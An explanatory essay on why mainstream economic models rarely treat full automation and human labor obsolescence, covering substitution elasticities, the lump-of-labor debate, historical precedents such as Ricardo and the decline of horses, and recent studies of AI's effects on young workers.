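# Why mainstream economics rarely models complete human labor obsolescence

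## What full automation means in an economic model

Full automation is the state in which machines can do every economically valuable task, whether or not anyone uses them for every task. Economists have studied automation since the first factories, but most of their models stop short of it. In these models, machines take over some tasks, people move to others, and some valuable human work remains however far the technology advances. Labor obsolescence, in which human work no longer earns a living or no longer matters for output, appears mostly as a limiting case, if at all. Economists disagree about whether this reflects good evidence or habit.

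Economists rarely model full automation, but some have. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, trace economists' awareness of the possibility to at least 1960, when Herbert Simon predicted that artificial intelligence would soon be able to replace all human labor. The models they survey include one inspired by Robin Hanson's 2001 work, in which robots are at first too expensive to compete with people and then become cheap. More recently, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek asked a conference of economists to take very capable AI as given and work out the consequences, as they describe in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. They also told participants that economists "need to radically increase our attention to AI", which suggests they thought the existing work was thin.

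### Output, wages and the labor share

A production function gives the output for any combination of inputs. With two inputs, capital K (machines, buildings, software) and labor L, economists write output as Y = F(K, L). For a bakery, the function would give the number of loaves that a given number of ovens and bakers can make in a day. Most models assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both the ovens and the bakers doubles the number of loaves.

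The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more unit of work, with the other inputs held fixed. If ten bakers make 500 loaves a day and an eleventh brings the total to 530, the marginal product is 30 loaves. In a competitive market, the wage equals the value of the marginal product. Trammell and Korinek explain this in terms of rival firms with the same production function. A baker who earns less than the value of 30 loaves will get a better offer from another bakery, and a bakery that has to pay more than that will let somebody go. The wage does not depend on how much the baker needs to live on.

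The labor share is the fraction of income paid for work. Eleven bakers paid 30 loaves each receive 330 of the 530 loaves, or 62%. Under constant returns, the other 200 loaves are exactly what the owners of the ovens and the building receive if they, too, are paid the marginal product of what they own. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labor share for American nonfarm businesses at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) put the peak at 66.2% at the end of 1960.

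Labor's share of income can fall while wages rise, though people often read a falling share as falling pay. In the year to that record low, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found hourly pay up 1.0% after inflation. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the decline in the share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They argue that automation can raise output enough for workers to earn more even as their share shrinks. The 16% estimate depends on their model of production, but the fact that the share and the wage can move in opposite directions is a matter of arithmetic.

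### How easily a machine replaces a worker

How far apart they move depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using about 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is roughly 0.5. Economists call the inputs complements when the elasticity is below one. A conventional taxi and its driver are close to the extreme case of zero, since a second taxi is worth nothing without a second driver. When the elasticity is infinite, the inputs are interchangeable, as a self-driving taxi and a taxi with a driver are for a passenger who only wants to get to the station.

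The usual formula is Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where A and B are the productivity of each input and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). If machines keep accumulating while the number of workers and their productivity stay the same, the results Trammell and Korinek set out for this formula imply four outcomes.

| Elasticity of substitution | What happens to the wage | What happens to the labor share |
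|---|---|---|
| Below one | Rises to a ceiling | Rises toward 100% |
| Exactly one | Keeps rising | Stays constant |
| Above one but finite | Keeps rising | Falls toward zero |
| Infinite | Does not move | Falls toward zero |

In the bottom row, machines substitute perfectly for workers, but that alone does not lower wages. When ρ equals one, the formula becomes Y = AK + BL, so one more worker adds B however many machines there are. Wages fall only if something else is scarce. If the model includes a fixed supply of land, for example, more machines have to share that land with human workers, which reduces what each worker adds. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and population aging, has a related result for a model with both ordinary and AI capital. More AI lowers the labor share exactly when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor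 is above one, while its effect on the wage changes sign at a higher threshold.

A task model breaks production into many tasks and assigns each to people or machines according to cost. This shows how automation changes who does what. Treating labor as a single input would hide this. In a restaurant, for example, machines might take orders and wash dishes while people cook and handle complaints. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) orders tasks by complexity and sets a threshold. People and machines are perfect substitutes in tasks below the threshold, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks are complements, just as a restaurant needs both clean dishes and food. The threshold rises as technology improves, and full automation arrives when it passes the most complex task that people perform.

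A definition of "every task" has to account for new jobs, which keep appearing. Korinek and Suh therefore define tasks far more finely than a job description does. Their example is prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems, which was a new job that combined the old abilities of drafting, reading, judging, and deciding whether to try again. A machine that can do every task in this sense can also do jobs nobody has invented yet. Full automation is much harder to imagine for an economist who defines tasks by job title.

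### Three claims in one word

A prediction that human labor will become obsolete can mean that machines will be able to do every task, that wages will fall below the cost of living, or that growth will no longer depend on people. These claims need not all be true together. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) formally separate two of them in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*.

Machines can do every task if, for any amount of labor ℓ working with machines m, some quantity of extra machines Δm could replace all the labor without reducing output: F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m), where F is the production function. This condition doesn't depend on prices, so it would hold even if the extra machines cost more than the whole economy produces.

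Labor is economically redundant, in Korinek and Juelfs's term, when its marginal product, and therefore its wage, falls below what a worker needs to survive, or F_ℓ(ℓ, m) < c₀. This definition depends only on prices.

Machines that can do all human work lower wages only once they cost less than the workers. Suppose a robot can do anything a person can, and a day's worth of human work from it costs $400. People earn $200 a day and need $40 a day to live. The robot's cost sets a ceiling on wages, but employers have no reason to buy one while that ceiling is above what people earn. If the cost halves every two years, it reaches $200 after two years, and wages then fall with it. Between six and seven years from the start, it drops below the $40 people need to live. Korinek and Juelfs run the same calculation from a starting cost of $1 billion down to a subsistence cost of $1,000 and get about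 40 years.

Living costs would also fall, since robots would make food and clothing more cheaply, so wages would become too low to live on only if they fell faster than prices. Korinek and Juelfs think this is likely if machines become increasingly better than people at turning energy and raw materials into output.

Wages can also fall below subsistence when machines cannot do everything. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs one worker to press the on-switch every morning. Labor is essential there, but a second worker would add almost nothing to output, so the market wage falls below subsistence. The wage also depends on how many people want work, and it could rise back above subsistence if a generous welfare system led enough of them to stay at home.

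Growth can stop depending on people while wages are still rising. In the third row of the table, where the elasticity is above one but finite, adding machines is enough to keep output growing without new workers or inventions, and wages rise too. Similarly, in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025), output after full automation comes to grow at the pace of computing capacity while wages stay above zero. Workers in either case could be comfortable, though growth would no longer depend on them.

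### Three replies

Economists give different reasons for leaving full automation out of their models.

One reply is that full automation will not happen. Korinek and Suh show that this requires human tasks to have no upper limit of complexity, so that the automation threshold can advance forever and still leave some tasks above it. If enough work consists of very complex tasks, wages may also rise forever. They also consider the possibility that task complexity is bounded because the human brain has finite computing capacity, in which case a steadily advancing threshold eventually passes the most complex task. Economic theory alone cannot settle which case describes human work, because the answer depends on facts about brains and machines. Korinek and Juelfs similarly argue that people could be innately superior at some things, but that no physical or economic law requires it.

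Another reason economists give for leaving out full automation is that it won't happen within the period their models cover. An economist forecasting the next ten years can reasonably leave it out while still thinking it possible, but that choice has to be reconsidered as the years pass. In 2022 Korinek and Juelfs cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines making people technologically redundant by the early 2060s. Three years later Agrawal and colleagues reported that some leaders of AI companies expected AI to match human intelligence in less than five years. These leaders aren't a representative sample and have products to sell, but full automation is no longer plainly outside the range of a ten-year model. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade run from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement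 on AI and the Economy* (2026). Short horizons also don't fully explain the omission. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* describes a survey in which leading growth economists expected growth of around 2% a year for the whole coming century.

The remaining reply is that people would still have paid work even if machines could do everything, because some customers might insist on a human priest or judge, or because machines might be needed for more valuable work. This is the boldest reply, since it has to hold in a world nobody has seen. It is also easy to overstate, because paid work may not provide a living wage, and a worker whom Korinek and Juelfs would call redundant may well have a job.

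Each standard argument supports only one of these three replies. Displaced workers have found new jobs for two centuries, which is evidence about whether there will always be tasks left for people, but it cannot show what anyone would earn if there were none. Comparative advantage, the principle that a producer who is worse at everything can still gain by specializing, concerns earnings after full automation and has no bearing on whether or when it happens. People in this debate often talk past one another because one side attacks one reply and the other defends a different one.

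### Tested reasons or inherited assumptions

Solid evidence supports the usual models. In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor observed that the growth rate of output per head and the labor share had both been roughly constant over long periods. The pattern held in other industrial countries and in the decades that followed, and Trammell and Korinek note that much growth research has since used models built to fit it. Studies in many settings find an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor well below one, which is the top row of the table, where more machines make workers more valuable. William Nordhaus looked for signs that machines were becoming good enough substitutes for workers to speed up growth, and found that the evidence as of 2020 was on balance against it. On this view, a modeler who adds full automation is replacing a well-tested description with a conjecture.

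Critics, many of them economists, see these as assumptions from a time when machines could do only some of the work. The American labor share has fallen, so one of Kaldor's constants already looks less constant. A deeper problem is that the elasticity estimates all come from economies where automation is partial. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Jakub Growiec showing that capital and labor can be complements while automation is partial and become substitutes once it is complete. Economists should therefore expect low estimates whether or not full automation is coming.

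Sometimes the assumption that people will keep working is built into the mathematics, where few readers would look for it. Korinek and Juelfs point out that some standard models simplify the algebra by treating the first moment of work as no burden to the worker. People in those models therefore keep working at any wage above zero. Wage data could not have revealed the problem, because wages have never been close enough to zero for the simplification to matter.

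## The lump-of-labor argument

When somebody predicts that machines will leave people without work, economists often reply that the prediction rests on the lump-of-labor fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do is lost to people. *The Nastiest Motives of Nasty People* (2018) quotes a paper in which Tito Boeri and colleagues call economists "active militants" against the idea. In the 2026 debate about AI, David George, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* that fear of a permanent underclass was the old fallacy "with updated branding".

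### From piece-work to the textbooks

The phrase originally had little to do with machines. In an 1891 article, David Schloss blamed workers' dislike of piece-work, which is pay by the item rather than by the hour, on a "theory of the Lump of Labour". This was the belief that there was only so much work to go round, and that each worker should take care not to do too much of it. Tom Walker, in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, points out that Schloss sympathized with the campaign for an eight-hour day and said the theory had nothing to do with the length of the working day.

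John Rae, who published a book on the eight-hour day in 1894, also supported it because he expected rested workers to produce as much in less time. For the same reason, he thought shorter hours would not create jobs, and he called the hope that they would an economic fallacy. Later writers applied Schloss's phrase, "lump of labor," to this fallacy. Students learned about it from Bye's *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1924, and then from Paul Samuelson's *Economics*, a standard first-year text from the 1950s through the 1970s. By then economists mostly used it to argue against work-sharing, the policy of cutting hours so that more people can have jobs.

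### How saved wages become new work

To illustrate the textbook refutation, suppose a factory employs 100 people at $200 a day and sells 1,000 chairs a day at $30 each. It then rents a machine for $3,000 a day, which allows 60 people to make the same number of chairs. The wage bill falls by $8,000 a day, so the factory is $5,000 a day better off after paying for the machine.

If rival factories rent the same machine, competition can push the price of a chair down to $25, saving chair buyers $5,000 a day. Without competition, the factory owner keeps the $5,000 as profit. The company that makes the machine gets the other $3,000. Either way, whoever now receives the $8,000 that used to pay 40 chair makers will spend or invest it. They might buy restaurant meals, haircuts or more chairs. Restaurants and barbers then need more staff and hire some of the 40.

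They may not hire all 40 workers. If two-thirds of the price of a meal goes to wages, as it did for a chair before the machine arrived, $8,000 of new spending pays the wages of about 27 people at $200 a day. Jobs for the other 13 depend on wages adjusting or total spending growing. Spending can grow without pushing up prices because the economy can now produce more, but this takes time and sensible policy. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* describes the same mechanism and warns that governments and central banks may be too slow to deal with short-term disruption.

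### Who believes in a fixed lump?

Walker mainly objects that economists attribute belief in a fixed amount of work to people who never held it. *Why economists dislike a lump of labor* (Walker, 2007) questions the authenticity of the charge and calls the explanations of it contradictory. The earlier chapter cites Jennifer Hunt's 1996 study of shorter hours in Germany, which began by attributing popular support for work-sharing to the fallacy but offered no evidence that supporters believed the amount of work was fixed. It also cites three dictionaries of economics that agree on what the fallacy is but disagree about what is wrong with it.

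Work-sharers also have an argument that doesn't assume a fixed amount of work. In 1909 the British economist Sydney Chapman argued that competition makes the working day too long. An employer who shortens it pays for the workers' recovery from fatigue, and a rival can then hire the rested workers away. If Chapman was right, shorter hours could lower costs and allow firms to sell more. Walker illustrates this with estimates that Edward Denison published in 1962. Cutting the week by 10%, from 42 hours to 37.8, would reduce each worker's output by only 5.6%, so keeping total output the same would take 5.9% more full-time workers. This calculation holds output fixed, as critics accuse work-sharers of doing, but Walker separately expects the lower costs to increase demand.

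Defenders of the textbook account can answer that some people do hold the belief. A common version is that older workers who delay retirement take jobs from the young. Age UK (2011), a charity for older people, thought this view widespread enough to publish a briefing against it. Defenders can also say that people rely on the premise without stating it. Anyone who concludes that there will be 40 fewer jobs because a machine does the work of 40 people has assumed that the total is fixed. And the account of how saved wages become new spending would be correct even if nobody had ever believed that the total was fixed.

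Walker said in *Facts or Fallacies Part III* that nobody had offered a substantive rebuttal of the two papers. Their criticism of the history looks largely right if one compares Schloss with the textbooks. It doesn't challenge the economics of the chair factory, but a critic who uses the charge against a forecast about AI now has to show that the forecaster assumed a fixed amount of work, which a forecast of full automation doesn't require.

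### When machines can do the new work too

Suppose a robot can cook, wait tables and cut hair for $40 a day. The chair factory still saves $8,000 a day on wages, and the money still reaches restaurants and barbers. But a restaurant owner with more customers can hire a person for $200 a day or use a robot for $40. The amount of work has grown, as in the textbook account, but the 40 chair makers may get none of it unless they accept $40 a day.

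The argument therefore needs another premise, that people will be better or cheaper than machines at enough of the new work. For most of the argument's history nobody had to state this, because machines such as the power loom could do only a narrow range of tasks. The economist Daniel Susskind calls the omission the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy", according to HRM, an Australian human resources magazine. He agrees that technology increases the amount of work, but denies that people will necessarily be best placed to do it. For example, satellite navigation helps human drivers today and will help driverless cars later. In a lecture, *The Economics of Work and Technology* (2025), he says that earlier fears of mass unemployment proved wrong partly because machines increased demand for people in tasks that were not yet automated, but full automation would leave no such tasks.

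Some who make the lump-of-labor charge do supply the missing premise. ITIF's *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026), from a Washington think tank, accuses "AI job-doomers" of the fallacy, but also lists work it expects humans to keep doing, including policing, plumbing and looking after toddlers. If that list is right, people will keep jobs, and the spending mechanism helps explain why there will be plenty of them. But the list is a forecast about technology, and an economist studying full automation has to set it aside.

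Unlimited work doesn't protect wages. Even if customers want ever more meals, a person can't earn more than it costs to have a robot do the same work, and that limit rises only if robots are in short supply.

### Byrnes's argument that unlimited work favors AGI

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes examines whether robots stay in short supply. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do any task a person can, given suitable hardware. Byrnes accepts that there is no lump of labor and argues that the consequences are much stranger than economists suppose.

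Economists expect wages to recover after a rise in population, because people find new things worth doing. They also expect the price of a manufactured product to come back down after a jump in demand, because factories expand and get better at making it. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, Byrnes says, socks would be expensive for a while, then cost about what they do now.

These two expectations rarely conflict because factories can't make workers, and manufactured goods such as socks can't find new uses for themselves. AGI would be a worker that factories can make. When the chips, electricity and robots it needs are expensive compared with what they earn, manufacturers profit by making more of them, which lowers the price. When they are cheap, people profit by finding new work for them, which raises the price again. Supply and demand would both keep growing, and the market would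 never reach equilibrium. Byrnes concludes that the economy would grow by far more than 100% a year. Most economists would call that absurd, but Byrnes thinks they cannot rule it out if they accept AGI and both expectations.

The effect on human workers depends on whether demand for AGI grows faster than supply. If it does, the price of AGI remains high and people can still earn a good living. If supply grows faster, wages fall toward the cost of running the machines. Byrnes expects wages to fall, and guesses that running the machines would cost well under $0.10 an hour, based on how much computation a human brain does.

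Some readers pointed out that economists already study markets in which supply, demand and price keep moving, so constant growth is not a breakdown of economics. This is fair, but it affects how we describe the outcome more than what the outcome is. Others asked what "high" and "low" prices are measured against, since a chip could become cheap relative to the whole economy and still be expensive relative to rice. This objection seriously weakens the contrast between the two expectations. It applies to wages too, since cheap AGI makes workers poorer only if their pay falls faster than prices. Scarce electricity or materials could also slow the race, though Byrnes expects AGI to find substitutes.

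Another objection is that final demand has to come from people, who buy films and meals for their own sake, whereas a machine buys things only to produce something else. Byrnes replied that ambitious projects create demand too, as when Jeff Bezos spends a fortune on rockets, and that AGI systems could pursue projects such as curing cancer. The critic answered that companies can't fund projects forever unless somebody pays for the results. A simpler reply is that, as long as people own the machines, whatever the machines earn is income that their owners can consume or invest. But people who own nothing and can't sell their labor would stop being customers unless they had some other income, such as welfare payments.

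One commenter imagined an economy with 100 times as many AI workers as people. If every AI has work and no person does, unemployment across both groups is about 1%. This economy has no shortage of work, and anyone who counted only jobs would think it was doing well.

### Shorter hours instead of fewer jobs

The American economist Dean Baker (2026) responds differently to fears about AI and jobs, arguing in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang* that even an enormous rise in productivity need not cause mass job loss, because people can work shorter weeks and years. His earlier article, *The GOP Wants to Put Workers Under AI's Thumb*, notes that workers in Germany, France and other wealthy countries work 20–25% fewer hours a year than Americans, and proposes that American overtime pay start after 34 or 36 hours a week instead of 40.

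Baker's rule of thumb is that 20% fewer hours means 20% more jobs. This comes close to treating the total number of hours as fixed, an assumption that economists have for a century attributed to advocates of work-sharing. Baker calls the rule a crude approximation, but it is more defensible here than usual because the worry is that AI will limit how many human hours employers want.

Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who said that 40% unemployment and a three-day week are the same thing. Both cut total hours by 40% from a five-day week, but only the three-day week leaves every worker with some wages. Tabarrok estimates that work took up about 30% of a person's life in 1870 and takes up about 10% now, so people have shared out large gains as free time before. But Fortune also found that executives whose staff use AI to finish eight hours' work in two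 are not sending them home, which is why Baker wants a change in the law.

Shorter hours help most when the remaining work pays well, because sharing work gives more people jobs but doesn't raise their daily pay. In Baker's scenario, the people still working are very productive, so they can afford to work less. But if cheap robots have pushed pay down to $40 a day, a worker who goes from five days a week to three earns $120 a week instead of $200.

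### The fears it answers

The lump-of-labor argument works well against the fears that people will run out of things to want and that each machine permanently removes a certain number of jobs from the economy. It also works against the complaint that immigrants or older colleagues take jobs from others, because they spend their wages and so create work. The argument is right if AI turns out to be an ordinary improvement in productivity. Baker cites a Congressional Budget Office projection that American productivity will grow by 1.5% a year over the next decade, compared with 2.4% between 1947 and 1973. At the projected pace, with many tasks still beyond the machines, new spending should create jobs for people.

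The argument is less reassuring for the 40 chair makers themselves, because it doesn't show that they will get the new jobs or how long they will wait for work. The new jobs may be in another town, require skills they lack, or pay less than $200 a day.

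## What two centuries of adjustment show

Economists who expect the displaced chair makers to find other work rely mainly on history. The fear that machines will leave people without work dates back to at least 1589, when, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Elizabeth I refused to patent a knitting machine because she thought it would make beggars of her subjects. John Maynard Keynes named this worry "technological unemployment" in 1930. Machines have never yet caused lasting mass unemployment, but some waves of mechanization hurt workers for decades, and in none of them could machines do everything.

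### Ricardo's second thoughts

David Ricardo, the leading English economist of his day, at first believed that machines benefited everybody, apart from the trouble of changing jobs. In 1821 he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he wrote that replacing people with machines was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

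His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and equipment and £13,000 is used to pay workers. Each year the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes £2,000 of this as profit and uses the other £13,000 to hire workers again. One year, half of the workers build a machine instead. By the end of that year, the workers have produced a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. The capitalist takes the usual £2,000 and is exactly as rich as before, but only £5,500 is left to hire workers, less than half the previous amount.

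Ricardo expected the effect to be milder in practice because firms introduce machines gradually and pay for them largely out of new savings, and higher profits leave more to save. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because capital would then go abroad.

In a letter that June to another economist, John Ramsay McCulloch, Ricardo went further and considered machines that could do all the work. There would then be no demand for labor, he wrote, and nobody could consume anything without owning or hiring a machine. The idea of full automation is almost as old as economics, and Ricardo's letter came well over a century before Herbert Simon's prediction about artificial intelligence.

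### Sixty years of slow wages

Ricardo was writing in the middle of what the economic historian Robert Allen calls "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory towns in the 1840s. In a 2009 paper of that name, Allen compared estimates of British output with Charles Feinstein's index of wages after inflation. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%, so pay relative to output per worker fell by nearly a quarter. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

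Allen argues that the new machines increased the demand for capital when savings were scarce, so profits rose first and wages followed once owners had reinvested enough of those profits. If he is right, a child who started work in a mill in 1780 was old before wages took off. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, measures prices differently and finds faster wage growth in the early decades, so historians still dispute how long the pause lasted and how severe it was.

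### The automation scare of the 1960s

American unemployment reached 7.1% in May 1961, and many people blamed automation. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that computer-controlled machines would break the link between jobs and income, and called for a guaranteed income for everyone. Later that year Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included the economist Robert Solow and the union leader Walter Reuther.

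The commission reported in February 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It blamed high unemployment on weak total spending. Events supported this view, since unemployment had by then fallen below 4% after a large tax cut and rising military spending, even though firms kept automating.

The commission thought displaced workers would need help, though economists sometimes cite its report as proof that the panic was foolish. It recommended government jobs for people who couldn't find other work, a minimum income for families, and two years of free college. Congress had also asked it only about the following ten years. Its answer was right for that period, but the commission did not mean it as a law about machines in general.

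### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

Half a century later, the economist David Autor asked the opposite question in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). The share of American workers employed on farms fell from 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, yet a larger share of the population had paid work at the end of the century than at the beginning.

Autor's best-known example is the cash machine. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010, but the number of bank tellers also rose slightly, from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. The remaining tellers spent more of their time selling loans and other services. Since 2010, however, the number of tellers has fallen by roughly a third as customers moved to banking by phone.

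Autor also reported that sales, office and factory jobs in the middle of the pay scale fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012, while work at the top and the bottom grew.

In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured how much of today's work is new. They compared editions of the Census Bureau's index of the job titles people write on their forms to see when titles such as airplane designer, wind turbine technician and sommelier first appeared. They estimate that about 60% of American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. The figure is rough because the census counts workers by occupation, not by individual title.

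This is probably the best single piece of evidence that people find new work. It also explains why forecasters who list threatened jobs tend to be too gloomy, because they can't foresee the new jobs that will appear. But the same study found that, since about 1980, automation has eroded demand for labor faster than before, while technologies that assist workers have not created demand any faster. And most new job titles, like prompt engineering, describe new uses of old abilities, so a machine with those abilities could do the new jobs too.

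### The horses

For most of the Industrial Revolution, horses had plenty of work too. Railways carried people and goods between cities, and horses carried them to and from the station. The number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to about 21 million. Then engines became small enough for cars, trucks and tractors, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee tell this story in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015).

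In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Clark notes that there was always some wage at which every British horse could have kept its job, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. Horses had become redundant in Korinek and Juelfs's sense.

The comparison between workers and horses is usually credited to Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel Prize in economics. In 1983 he predicted that people would lose their place in production as horses had lost theirs to the tractor. He and Faye Duchin also estimated that new automation would let the American economy of 2000 make a given set of goods with over 20 million fewer workers. American employment grew by about 27 million between 1986, when their book came out, and 2000, partly because people bought more goods, whereas the estimate had held the quantity of goods fixed.

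The strongest work-related reply to the comparison with horses is that horses couldn't learn new trades. A farmhand who lost his job to a machine could become a mechanic or a driver, and often did. Horses mainly supplied muscle power, which engines replaced. People can do thousands of things, and before AI no machine could plausibly rival them at more than a few. This explains why people did well when horses did not, but it also means that whether people continue to do well depends on there being trades that machines have not learned.

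Two other replies concern income and politics. Somebody who loses a job to a machine may own shares in the company that makes it, and people can vote for taxes, welfare payments or limits on machines. Horses could do neither, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. Both differences could keep people from the horses' fate, although the first helps only those who own enough. But neither is a reason to expect jobs, since people could live on dividends or government checks and avoid poverty even if machines did all the work.

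### Why the past barely separates two theories

Anyone who forecasts from history has to decide which past cases the new one resembles, which statisticians call the reference-class problem. If AI belongs with the power loom, the tractor and the computer, then people have found new work every time. If it belongs with machines that could do all the work of whatever they competed with, the main precedent is the horse. Economists can't use the data to choose between these classes, because the choice depends on what caused the outcomes. Most put AI in the first class, often without saying that this is a choice.

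Bayes' rule shows how little the long record helps. Suppose someone in 1820 thinks three theories equally likely, then watches twenty decades in which people keep finding work. Each such decade has a 95% chance under the first two theories in the table, allowing for the occasional war or depression, and a 50% chance under the third. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting credence in each theory by the probability of what happened under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

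| Theory | Credence in 1820 | Chance of twenty such decades | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People always find new work | 33% | 36% | 50% |
| People find new work until machines match them at everything | 33% | 36% | 50% |
| New machines leave more and more people permanently without work | 33% | One in a million | Almost 0% |

The historical record refutes the third theory, which is the target of lump-of-labor arguments. It doesn't favor either of the other two, because they differ only about a situation that has never occurred.

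Two centuries of continued human work don't favor the first theory over the second, because no machine in that time could do everything a person could, and in such decades both theories predict the same thing. A defender of the first theory might answer that the second left room for work to end sooner, and it didn't. Suppose we start with 50% credence in each theory, and the second gives machines a 2% chance of catching up in each decade. The probability of this not happening in twenty decades is about 67%, so somebody who knew only that people were still working would now put the first theory at 60% and the second at 40%. Knowing that no machine had caught up returns the credences to 50% each.

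Some past forecasts of when machines would match human workers were wrong. Chicago Booth Review quotes Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. His error is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weak evidence about whether machines will ever reach that point.

### The labor market since ChatGPT

We can only test the two theories against each other in a period when machines can do a large part of what people do. The years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 are the closest we have. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the results so far are mixed and that AI's effect on the whole economy is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

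The most discussed study uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll software company. Its first version, from August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's November version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), put the decline at 16% after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, put it at 19%.

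The 19% relative decline is the employment gap that opened between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both groups started at 100, the first is now at 89 and the second at 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. The three published figures overstate how fast the gap has grown. Measured the same way throughout, it was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

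Several details point to AI as the cause. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employment has fallen in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but it is flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and account for remote work and rising interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

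Other details weigh against AI as the explanation. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, part of it began before AI was widely used, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive and say they cannot yet tell how much AI has contributed.

Young people are mostly missing out on being hired rather than losing jobs they had. This fits Jason Furman's account of his own career at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which he chaired under President Obama. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimates that AI under senior direction could do 95% of his work there as a junior staffer in the 1990s, and that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's 35 did when he ran it. He thinks AI could not do the chair's job, which is largely meetings, briefings and testimony. This is one person's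 judgment about one unusual office, but it shows how AI could reduce junior hiring without any experienced worker losing a job.

The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for new graduates with the most exposed majors, and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both can be right, because the second study covers all recent graduates, most of whom did not choose the most exposed majors, and a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop still counts as employed.

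Danish data can show whether the firms that use AI are the ones that hire fewer young people, which none of these American studies can do. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations to government records of pay and hours. It compares changes in earnings between chatbot users and similar people who did not use chatbots. The average difference was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%, even though many users said that chatbots saved them time. Young people in exposed occupations also fared worse in Denmark, but the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

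Chatbots did change the content of work. About 17% of users at workplaces with AI programs had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the chatbot wrote, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one.

The Danish study is good evidence against the simplest account of the American gap, in which a firm adopts AI and then stops hiring juniors. But a firm might also hire less because it expects AI to do the work next year, or because a rival with AI has taken its customers. Comparing users with non-users can miss both. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before the American gap widened from 15% to 19%.

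Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab looked at the whole American workforce. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people in the most threatened occupations should fall. They reported in an article for Brookings that the mix of occupations had stayed broadly stable for 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. A later Budget Lab report, which Fortune (2026) quoted in February, again found "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level". Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree there is no economy-wide displacement. Workers aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the labor force, so their troubles hardly show in the total.

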